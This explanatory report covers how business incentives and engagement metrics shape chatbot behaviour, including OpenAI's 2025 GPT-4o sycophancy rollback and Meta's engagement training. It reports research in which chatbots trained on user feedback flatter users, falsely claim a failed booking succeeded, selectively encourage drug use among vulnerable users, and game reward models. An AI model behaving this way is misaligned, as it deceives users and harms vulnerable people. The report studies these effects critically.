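The promise does not cover how often people visit or what kinds of task they bring, which are worth more to OpenAI than minutes. OpenAI's other promise, that ads do not influence answers, may protect Hanna better. If ChatGPT ended a reply by offering to find her more caterers, the offer would be part of the answer, so on a natural reading OpenAI has promised not to tune it for advertisers. An outsider would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept that promise, because the same offer could simply be helpful. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures.

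### Usage fees and business contracts

Developers who build on a company's models pay for the amount of text the models read and write. Their spending can rise without better outcomes, although Friar describes it as growing "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". For example, a model that takes twice as many words to fix the same fault in a program costs the customer about twice as much. Developers watch their bills and can move to a competitor, which limits this extra spending.

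What a developer pays an AI company does not depend on whether the use is good for the end user, but the company can turn down revenue from uses that may be harmful. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many of its users were falling in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to allow this. Some thought it risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

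In business contracts, the buyer is usually not the user. A manager deciding whether to renew will want to know whether staff use the product and whether it saves them time. Business contracts therefore reward quick, accurate work more directly than advertising does. They also reward breadth, since a tool used by the whole venue justifies a larger contract than one used only by the bookings desk. Friar hopes that AI will become "an operating layer for knowledge work", and OpenAI said in September that 2.5 million businesses use its products. If Hanna's employer bought licences for everyone, the range of tasks she used the product for would depend partly on what her manager expected of her.

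Personal use can lead to these contracts. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* notes that people who used their own accounts for work often persuaded their employers to buy the enterprise version. If consumers now use ChatGPT more for their private lives, that could help the advertising business but reduce enterprise sales. New tasks like Hanna's shopping could therefore bring in more advertising revenue, while work tasks like her spreadsheets would be more likely to lead to an enterprise sale.

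### What a return rate can reveal

In its August 2025 statement of goals, OpenAI said it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that its agent could book an appointment or summarise an inbox while the user was out of the app. This position on time spent mostly matches the company's incentives, because a subscriber who gets her answer in two messages costs less to serve than one who needs six.

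OpenAI does, however, count users' return each day, week or month as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In the same statement, it predicts that people ChatGPT helps will use it for more tasks and keep paying for it. It thus treats wider use as both a result of good service and a source of revenue. This is a reasonable account of how a useful product grows, but it gives OpenAI no way to notice when wider use isn't good for people.

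A return rate has advantages over the measures that OpenAI rejected. Padding a single conversation can't raise it directly, because a day with one message counts the same as a day with ninety. It also reflects disappointments that come too late for a thumbs-down. If the chatbot recommends a caterer who never turns up, Hanna may have already rated the answer highly, but she will hesitate to ask again.

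Return visits don't show why a user comes back. Suppose that writing an email with the chatbot takes her two minutes. In January she could write one alone in five minutes, so the chatbot saved her three. In October she needs twenty minutes alone, so it saves her eighteen. The chatbot has not improved, but it now saves her six times as much time. Her visits are useful to her in both months, and OpenAI would be right to interpret them that way, but fifteen of the eighteen minutes saved in October only make up for skill she has lost since January.

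The opposite mistake is also possible. Someone who uses a chatbot to learn how to write a difficult email, and then stops using the chatbot because they have learned it, counts as a lost user even though they got what they wanted.

Frequent use does not mean that someone is doing well. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is good evidence against treating a high return rate as a sign of wellbeing, but only weak evidence that use harms people, because the pattern may arise partly from unhappy people turning to a chatbot more.

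The period over which a company measures return visits also matters. Hanna writes to caterers about twice a week, so a weekly return rate is a fair test of whether the chatbot helps with that, but a daily rate is not. However good the drafts are, she has no caterer to write to on the other days, so she can become a daily user only by using the chatbot for other tasks. For anyone whose original task is occasional, a goal of daily use is in practice a goal of wider use, even if nobody at the company has thought of it that way.

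### From a number to a target

OpenAI did not always track how often people used its product. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to count hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. This was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by how impressive the research was. He recalled their reaction as "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" By April 2025, when OpenAI was choosing between versions of an update to its GPT-4o model, the rate at which people came back had become an important measure.

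In October 2025, two months after the statement of goals, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's internal messages, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

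A company can increase its daily users by 5% with very little change in how often each person uses its product. If 100 people each open ChatGPT three days a week, about 43 of them use it on an average day. The company could reach its target by finding five more people like them, or by getting the original 100 to open the app 3.15 days a week, which is about one extra day every seven weeks. Nobody would notice so small a change or have reason to connect it with a goal in a memo.

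The memo doesn't contradict the August statement, in which OpenAI openly said that it watched returns. But the memo made the return rate a target. When a company only observes its return rate, a rise is some evidence that the product has improved. The same rise is weaker evidence once staff have a deadline for raising the rate, because they then have reason to try whatever works. Of the four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish, this was a target for people, set over a few months. The reporting doesn't show that anyone turned it into a reward signal. Staff could have met the target by fixing faults and giving better answers, and the memo had other goals that the newspaper didn't describe.

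The pressure on OpenAI has since shifted from user growth to revenue. The company reportedly missed a goal of one billion users by early 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), but had passed that number by August. Its annualised revenue stayed near $50 billion from late September to the end of November, below its projections. In December, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company wanted employees to focus on short-term revenue rather than user growth. If so, the 5% goal is a poor guide to its present priorities. OpenAI would then gain more from persuading an existing user to upgrade, click on ads or start using the product at work than from adding a free user worth a few dollars a year.

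### Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta

Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of its chatbot. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase how much time people spend with the chatbot and how often they return. It says these measures "aren't necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful", because the most useful exchange may be short and need no follow-up. OpenAI treats one of these measures as a sign of usefulness.

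Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look into stress, surroundings and habits, while one funded by ads would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. The company adds that once advertising incentives are introduced, they tend to spread into revenue targets and product decisions.

A promise not to show ads is easier to hold a company to than one about what it optimises, because anyone can check whether Claude shows ads. But the promise covers only one of the four sources of revenue. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions, and the formula for Hanna's subscription also applies to a Claude subscriber. When Anthropic writes that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer", it overstates its case, because the company still earns more if people renew and find more uses for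 the product. Anthropic also benefits from contrasting itself with companies that show ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes its Super Bowl campaign, which used the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic has left open the possibility of changing this policy, and promises to explain its reasons if it does.

Forrester points out that Microsoft showed ads in its Copilot chatbot well before OpenAI began showing ads. Microsoft also sells software to businesses, so it has reasons to want both Copilot users who shop and users who do more of their office work with it.

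A chatbot that answers questions competes with the search pages where Google already sells ads, so Google has a strong reason to earn money from the answers too. Axios (2026) reports that the advertising group WPP Media expects ads in generative AI to bring in $100 billion worldwide by 2030, much of it going to OpenAI and Google.

Meta's position is the closest to the social media case. It makes nearly all its money from ads in its apps, so a chatbot that brought people back to those apps could earn back its cost even if it showed no ads itself. Meta therefore has more to gain from frequent visits than a company that earns its money from subscriptions, but this doesn't show what Meta tells its chatbot teams to maximise.

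## How do engagement goals change the way a model behaves?

Engagement goals can make a model more flattering, more cheerful or more eager to keep talking, even if nobody at the company wants that. Staff choose a metric, such as thumbs-up ratings or daily return visits, and keep the changes that raise it. The resulting behaviour depends on the metric and can be surprising. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a Meta chatbot to earn more heart reactions, and it said goodbye more often and asked fewer follow-up questions.

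### From users' reactions to the model

Users' behaviour can influence a model through a reward signal, an A/B test or the system prompt.

Training on reward signals changes the model itself. These signals often come from a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate a response. Because training scores a huge number of responses, it can change many small behaviours at once. If users tend to press thumbs-up when the chatbot praises their drafts, the next version will probably praise drafts more.

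In an A/B test, the company chooses between finished models. It gets much less information this way, because each candidate produces only one set of results. But it can use measures such as return visits, which are hard to train on because Hanna's return on Tuesday could depend on anything that happened on Monday. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than reactions.

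Staff can also change the model's behaviour by adding a sentence to the system prompt, such as an instruction to match the user's mood. They might write it because usage has fallen, and keep it because an A/B test goes well.

### How flattery can accumulate

Suppose that the company behind Hanna's chatbot has four candidates for its next update, and that each extra point of usefulness adds 0.2 percentage points to the share of users who return the next day, while each extra point of flattery adds 0.1.

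| Model | Usefulness | Flattery | Next-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50 | 20 | 40.0% |
| Candidate A | 56 | 18 | 41.0% |
| Candidate B | 54 | 27 | 41.5% |
| Candidate C | 47 | 25 | 39.9% |
| Candidate D | 51 | 14 | 39.6% |

The company measures only the last column, so it releases B. Candidate A is more useful than B and flatters less than the current model, but it scores half a point lower than B in that column. The next four candidates start from B, so their starting flattery score is 27 instead of 20.

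Flattery rises over many rounds even if candidates are as likely to be less flattering than the current model as more flattering. Suppose usefulness and flattery vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The candidate with the best return rate is then, on average, 4.6 points more useful and 2.3 points more flattering than the current model. After ten rounds, the chatbot has gained 46 points of usefulness and 23 of flattery, without anyone asking for more flattery. If the company could have chosen by usefulness alone, it would have gained 51 points of usefulness and, on average, no flattery.

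The problem gets worse when usefulness is hard to improve. If the candidates' usefulness varies by only 2 points, each round adds 1.3 points of usefulness and 4 of flattery, because flattery now explains most of the difference in return rates.

All this assumes that flattery brings people back. If it annoyed them, the same procedure would gradually remove it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general result about when selection spreads a trait. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that uses people's ratings.) If a system writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the share of responses with the trait changes by:

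change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Here g is 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the share of all responses that score no higher than this one. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the trait tends to go with a very high score. Suppose 20% of responses are flattering, and the average flattering response scores better than 65% of all responses. Keeping the better of two responses then raises the flattering share to 2 × 0.2 × 0.65, or 26%. The same formula applies when choosing between models, if the candidates are independent draws from the same process.

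Shapira and colleagues also tested whether existing reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common, and on the others it made agreement less common. Selecting responses by score can therefore make a model more honest if honest responses score better.

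A single A/B test exerts very little selection pressure on a model. Choosing one of four candidates conveys at most two bits of information, far less than a model picks up in training. Real tests are also noisy, so the best candidate doesn't always win. A/B tests alone would therefore be a slow way to make a blunt model flattering. But companies run many of them. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Staff can also design the next candidates to resemble the winner.

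An A/B test doesn't change the candidate models it compares, but choosing the most flattering one still makes the product more flattering. The candidates also don't vary at random. If a reward signal has already made one much more flattering than the rest, a single A/B test can be enough to release that model to every user.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions, picked the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version that staff came to call HH stood out. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

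OpenAI also had a less formal test, the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model to see how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, reported that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In its milder public account, OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing.

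OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of its testers' impressions. It released HH to users on 24 and 25 April. Users began complaining at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

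On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning to an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI's update included new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

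An example with invented scores shows how giving more weight to predicted thumbs-up can make training favour flattery. Hanna asks for an opinion on a draft with a serious mistake. A response that points out the mistake scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a response that praises the draft scores 6 and 9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total and predicted thumbs-up 10%, the critical response scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering response scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4. Training then favours flattery even though neither signal has changed and a thumbs-up can still be useful information.

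The system prompt may have contributed too. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". So all three routes were probably involved. A reward signal encouraged the flattery, the flattering version did better in an A/B test, and the system prompt may have made the flattery worse. How much each contributed is unclear. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

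The A/B test also can't show that flattery brought people back, because HH differed from the other candidates in several ways. Users may have returned because its answers were better or its memory more useful. The test does show that OpenAI's measures couldn't detect the problem. OpenAI's written guidelines prohibited sycophancy in its models, but none of its pre-launch tests checked for it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

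After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add such tests and would let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results were good. In the example with four candidates, this would mean measuring flattery and rejecting B. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not help if OpenAI measures satisfaction by return visits, because HH had done well on those too.

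The rollback didn't remove all the flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. As with candidate B, the flattery came with improvements. GG was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding, so OpenAI didn't want to go back further. Two updates are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with a model becoming more flattering with each release.

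OpenAI later reversed the pattern with GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

### Where the flattery comes from

OpenAI's diagnosis fits a common explanation of sycophancy, that models learn it from people's ratings. Recent research suggests that these ratings are at most part of the cause.

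*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three families of models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. It measured sycophancy by testing whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, agreed with users' stated opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice. Most of the sycophancy was already present after training on example responses, before any training on preferences. In one family, training on example responses raised sycophancy on the advice test from 53% to 84%. Training on preferences then increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

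*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined people's preferences between responses in three large datasets. People tended to choose the more agreeable response, but only a little more often than the less agreeable one. In the dataset with the largest gap, the preferred response was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time. In the dataset with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore appropriate.

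Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses to their own questions, was an important exception. When users made unjustified claims about morality or their relationships, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 percentage points. A question about Hanna's quarrel with her sister could easily include such a claim. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they asked the question themselves, because people who hold a misconception will reward an answer that repeats it. In ChatGPT, the person who gives a thumbs-up is always the person who asked the question.

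A company can also make a model more sycophantic without ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This partly supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. Training for a pleasant personality can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when users also stated their belief.

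These findings count against the idea that human ratings create sycophancy from nothing. They are weaker evidence about engagement, because the preference datasets record opinions about individual responses, not whether people came back. The models Yang and colleagues tested were also much smaller than those behind ChatGPT. If models are sycophantic before they learn from preferences, a company's candidate models will probably differ in how sycophantic they are, so choosing between them with an A/B test could affect how sycophantic the released model is.

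### Training on what users do

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, published early experiments on training for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used records of users' behaviour to train a reward model. They left the chatbot unchanged. It wrote four responses to each message, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

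Researchers tested chatbots with three different reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days, comparing them with a chatbot that had no reward model. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second predicted whether the user would accept the response without pressing the button for a new one, and the third predicted both.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
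|---|---|---|
| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that predicted whether users would continue the conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The one that predicted whether users would accept the response barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by twice as much. A company that trains for longer sessions may therefore get a different model from one that trains for return visits. The second reward model also seems closer to a measure of quality, since people ask for a new response when they dislike the old one. But Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether users were better off.

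In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training a chatbot on user feedback can lead it to deceive users. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

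In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as taking drugs, and the chatbot came to provide it, even when only 2% of users rewarded it. The chatbot behaved normally with everyone else because it could identify the vulnerable users from descriptions of their character or other cues in the conversation. An A/B test that compared averages would probably miss this.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety training data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the total. When another model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped making the false claims about bookings but started talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models.

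Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour. Their experiments show how training on such feedback can change a model, but not how often real users give it.

Han and colleagues later used reactions from users of Meta AI, a general chatbot. They chose heart reactions partly because these correlated with retention. When hearts made up a 10-percentage-point higher share of a new user's first-day reactions, the odds of that user still being active in the second week were 8% higher. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety.

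In a live A/B test, giving hearts a small weight raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Only about one message in a thousand got a heart, so the larger gain was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The model became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in roleplay, relationship support and companionship. But its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the large one.

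The larger weight also raised the share of responses containing "bye" from 0.7% to 2.8%. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model could earn hearts by ending conversations, sometimes before the user had finished. Follow-up questions can prolong conversations, and both trained versions asked about half as many as the original. Training on users' reactions therefore doesn't always produce a model that tries to keep people talking, even when developers choose a reaction for its link to retention, as the team did with hearts.

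### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another team at Meta, describes in detail how the team trained models specifically for engagement over 15 development cycles in 15 months. The models power characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, mainly for entertainment and social connection. The team tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more afterwards.

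Nie and colleagues define their goal as improving the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement:

breadth = average share of periods in the test when a user was active

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who were active at all

Suppose four people use the app on 7, 4, 3 and 0 days of a week and send 70, 30, 20 and 0 messages. If we measure breadth in days and depth in messages, breadth is 14 out of a possible 28 days, or 50%, and depth is 120 messages divided by the three people who used the app, or 40. If the person who sent 20 messages stops using the app, depth rises to 50 while breadth falls to 39%. A team that looked only at depth could mistake the loss of its lighter users for progress.

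Each cycle has roughly the same steps:

1. The team collects recent conversations, filters them for privacy and safety, and selects a varied sample.
2. Annotators compare pairs of responses and choose the more engaging one. They also mark unnecessary refusals and repetitive phrases, and rewrite poor responses.
3. The team trains a reward model to predict the annotators' choices, and smaller models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether they will send another message within ten minutes.
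4. Existing models write several responses to each prompt, and the team fine-tunes the new model on the highest-scoring ones, along with safety and general training data.
5. The team makes further corrections using pairs of better and worse responses, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score.
6. After offline checks, the new model goes into a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

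If the results are good, the team releases the model and uses its conversations as data for the next cycle. In one A/B test, a model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more depth than one trained on prompts from older versions.

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both breadth and depth. The largest gains from a single version were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the growth came from new features. Letting the model send unrequested pictures, together with other changes, increased breadth by 2.1%. Engagement also rose over the whole period, but Nie and colleagues don't attribute all of that rise to the models.

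Many of the changes look like improvements for users. In real users' conversations, unnecessary refusals fell from over 20% of responses to under 5%, and preachy responses became less common. Early versions broke their character's instructions in 26.6% of test responses, compared with 5.8% for the eighth version. The share of responses with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, which may not be good for someone who needs to hear bad news.

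The models lost some ability at other tasks. The general-purpose model that the team started from scored 68% on a difficult maths test, but the seventh version scored 50.5%. On one programming test, the score fell from 86% to 66.6%. These losses matter little to someone chatting with a fictional character, but they would matter more if a company trained a general assistant the same way.

A style could also become more pronounced without being directly rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that training couldn't favour them directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the model was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

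The twelfth version was the one that failed with real users. Breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The reward model had scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on conversations with internal testers. The model had become good at earning a high score without becoming more engaging. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%.

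Other safeguards include automatic safety checks on characters and conversations, testers who try to provoke unsafe responses, and monitoring of length, emojis and stock phrases. The team also decided not to use predictions of users' behaviour as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Like Han and colleagues, they found that people often react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common, and compared the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy. People also tend not to give clarifying questions a thumbs-up, so training on ratings would favour long answers over asking what the user meant. The team still used two of these predictions, whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue, to help choose responses for fine-tuning.

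These safeguards deal with unsafe content, annoying style and training that fails to raise engagement. Nie and colleagues do not list flattery or dependence among their main measures of responses, and they judge the A/B tests by breadth and depth. The twelfth version counted as a failure because people chatted less, but by the same measures it would have been a success if it had kept them chatting for longer than they wanted.

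## Which product features prompt people to use AI for more things?

Features that suggest a new task or make one easier to hand over are the most likely to get people to use AI for more things. Examples include proactive offers, buttons inside other software and agents that can read a user's files. Flattery, cliffhangers and expressions of friendship are more likely to lengthen conversations or bring people back. There is little direct evidence that any feature leads people to use AI for more things, because researchers have run few experiments on single features and mostly measured messages and visits.

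### What each feature does

Hanna will give her chatbot a new kind of task only if she thinks of it and asking seems like less trouble than doing the task herself. Some features make one or both of these more likely. Others only keep her talking about the task she came with, or bring her back to do it again. The table sorts common features by the effects one would expect from how they work.

| Feature | Longer conversation | More visits | New kinds of task |
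|---|---|---|---|
| Open text box | No | No | Yes, if the user thinks of them |
| Suggested prompts | Yes | Not directly | Only if they leave the current subject |
| Teaser endings | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Proactive offers | Yes | Not directly | Yes, if they offer a different kind of work |
| Memory | Not much | Yes | Yes, by making them quicker to explain |
| Notifications and briefings | No | Yes | Yes, if they cover something new |
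| Buttons in other software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agents connected to email or files | No | Yes | Yes |

An open text box accepts any request. Someone comparing price quotes in a spreadsheet needs to know which functions to use, but with a chatbot they can paste in the quotes and ask. However, the box doesn't show people what they could ask for, which is a problem for a company that wants them to find more uses. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that non-experts often struggle to phrase useful questions to chatbots.

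Suggested prompts deal with this by showing questions that the user can click. A suggestion to shorten the email Hanna has just drafted keeps her on the same task, while one about chasing an unpaid invoice could give her a new use for the chatbot. A proactive offer works in much the same way, but it is part of the answer. It comes just after the chatbot has done something useful, which is a good moment to persuade her.

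Memory of past conversations makes it easier to hand a task to a chatbot. Suppose Hanna needs six minutes to compare two catering quotes herself. With a chatbot that has no memory, she spends four minutes explaining the venue, the budget and the guests' diets, and two minutes reading the answer, so she saves no time. If the chatbot already has those details, she can type one line and finish in under three minutes, which makes the task worth handing over even if the answer is no better. Memory also gives her a reason to stay with the same product, because she would have to explain everything again to a competitor's chatbot. It can also make a chatbot more flattering, as The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports it did in the GPT-4o update.

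A notification can bring Hanna back to her chatbot on a day when she had no task in mind. If it only reminds her of an unfinished conversation, she makes an extra visit but doesn't use the chatbot for anything new. A briefing she didn't ask for can lead to a new use. Suppose the chatbot sends her a summary of the coming week's bookings each morning, and one day the summary includes a caterer who hasn't confirmed. She may start relying on the chatbot to keep track of suppliers without ever deciding to.

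Buttons in existing software let people use AI where they already work. If Hanna's email program has a button that drafts a reply to each message, she doesn't have to open a chatbot, copy the message or write a request. The company that owns the software decides which assistants people can use inside it. In January 2026, for example, WhatsApp moved to restrict other companies' general-purpose chatbots. Eltigani and colleagues note that OpenAI and Perplexity then retired their WhatsApp assistants. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, has its own assistant in the app.

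Agents carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and during 2026 OpenAI extended its agents to more of users' messages, files and purchases. In August it offered business customers a plugin that can search their text messages on a Mac and prepare or send new ones, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026). In September it added files from Box, Dropbox and SharePoint, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for November introduce ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent buy a sweater or book a hotel with a saved card once the user approves the purchase.

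With this kind of access, Hanna no longer has to copy anything into a chat, and the agent can find tasks she hasn't mentioned. If it could read her text messages, it could find the argument with her sister and offer to write the next reply. She may also hand over more of each task. A chatbot can help her choose a caterer, but an agent with her card could also place the order.

### A WhatsApp chatbot that suggested new topics

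Companies rarely publish the instructions behind their suggested prompts. Eltigani and colleagues published theirs for WaLLM, a general-purpose chatbot they ran on WhatsApp for 15 months. They analysed the first 11 months of use by 96 people recruited from Pakistan, Sudan and African diaspora communities in the United States.

For each question a user typed, a language model wrote six follow-up questions. It was instructed to pique the user's interest and "make them want to keep using the chatbot". The first two questions had to go deeper into the same topic, the next two had to cover a closely related one, and the last two had to introduce a completely new topic that was only loosely connected. If a user had asked how to complain to a caterer, the first two might have been about the tone of the email, the next two about cancelling a contract, and the last two about coping with stress at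 work.

The last two suggested questions were an open attempt to get people to ask about more things, but users rarely chose them. Users picked a suggestion next in only 4.3% of the cases where they could, and 89% of their selections were one of the first two questions. So at most about five answers in every thousand led someone to a question outside the original topic.

The first two questions always appeared as buttons, while the other four were hidden behind a third button, so users may simply have picked what they could see. The result therefore doesn't show that people dislike suggestions on new topics. Shuffling the order of the questions would have helped to separate the two explanations.

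Users had to press a button and wait to see even the first two suggestions. Eltigani and colleagues contrast this with ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, which let users open related questions directly from each response. Most of the questions its users asked came from those suggestions. The two chatbots had different users and purposes, but the contrast suggests that an extra step can greatly reduce how often people use suggestions. A company could therefore influence what people ask by changing which suggestions it displays.

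WaLLM also had a list of popular questions from other users, which may have done more to broaden what people asked. The questions people chose most often included how to care for ageing parents and whether late marriages are better than early ones. Someone who had only looked up facts with the chatbot could see from the list that others asked it about their families. But many people didn't need the list to prompt them, as 18% of those who typed their own questions in their first session asked for personal advice.

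For nearly two months, starting three weeks after the launch, the researchers sent every user a popular question each day. Twice as many users were active on days with a message as on days without one. In the 24 hours after a message, only 44% of sessions started with a question the user had typed, compared with 84% at other times, so many people were responding to the chatbot's suggestions.

Eltigani and colleagues didn't choose the message days at random, so this is only a correlation. They sent the messages when the service was new and people were probably curious about it anyway. Of the 47 users they examined more closely, 33 had their last session while the messages were still going out, so daily reminders didn't keep most of these people using the chatbot. The study is also weak evidence about typical users, because eight people sent 83% of the typed questions.

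Suggested replies may also make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice, as they did in an earlier study cited by Eltigani and colleagues. In their own sample, about 9% of WaLLM's answers were unacceptable, mostly because they were wrong or out of date, and users left nearly two thirds of these unchallenged.

### ChatGPT's teaser endings

In March 2026, people on X complained that ChatGPT's answers had begun to end like clickbait. On 16 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

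A teaser holds back something the model could have included in its answer. Suppose Hanna asks a chatbot to summarise a caterer's quote, and it ends by saying that one line catches out most venues and asking if she wants to know which. She has to send another message to get a complete answer, which lengthens the conversation but keeps her on the same task. A proactive offer, such as checking the quote against last year's, may introduce a task she hadn't considered. Both can begin with "If you want…", so an update that discourages the phrase could reduce proactive offers as well as teasers.

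OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, promising fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and a smoother flow of conversation (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). Users reported teasers from several GPT-5 models, so the launch of this one doesn't easily explain them, even though a model that avoids dead ends too much might also leave its answers unfinished.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* reports two tests of where the teasers come from. The question "How can I rake my yard?" had often produced teasers in ChatGPT, but none appeared in 450 answers from several GPT-5 models run without a system prompt. There were also none in 864 answers that eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to randomly selected questions from a standard test set.

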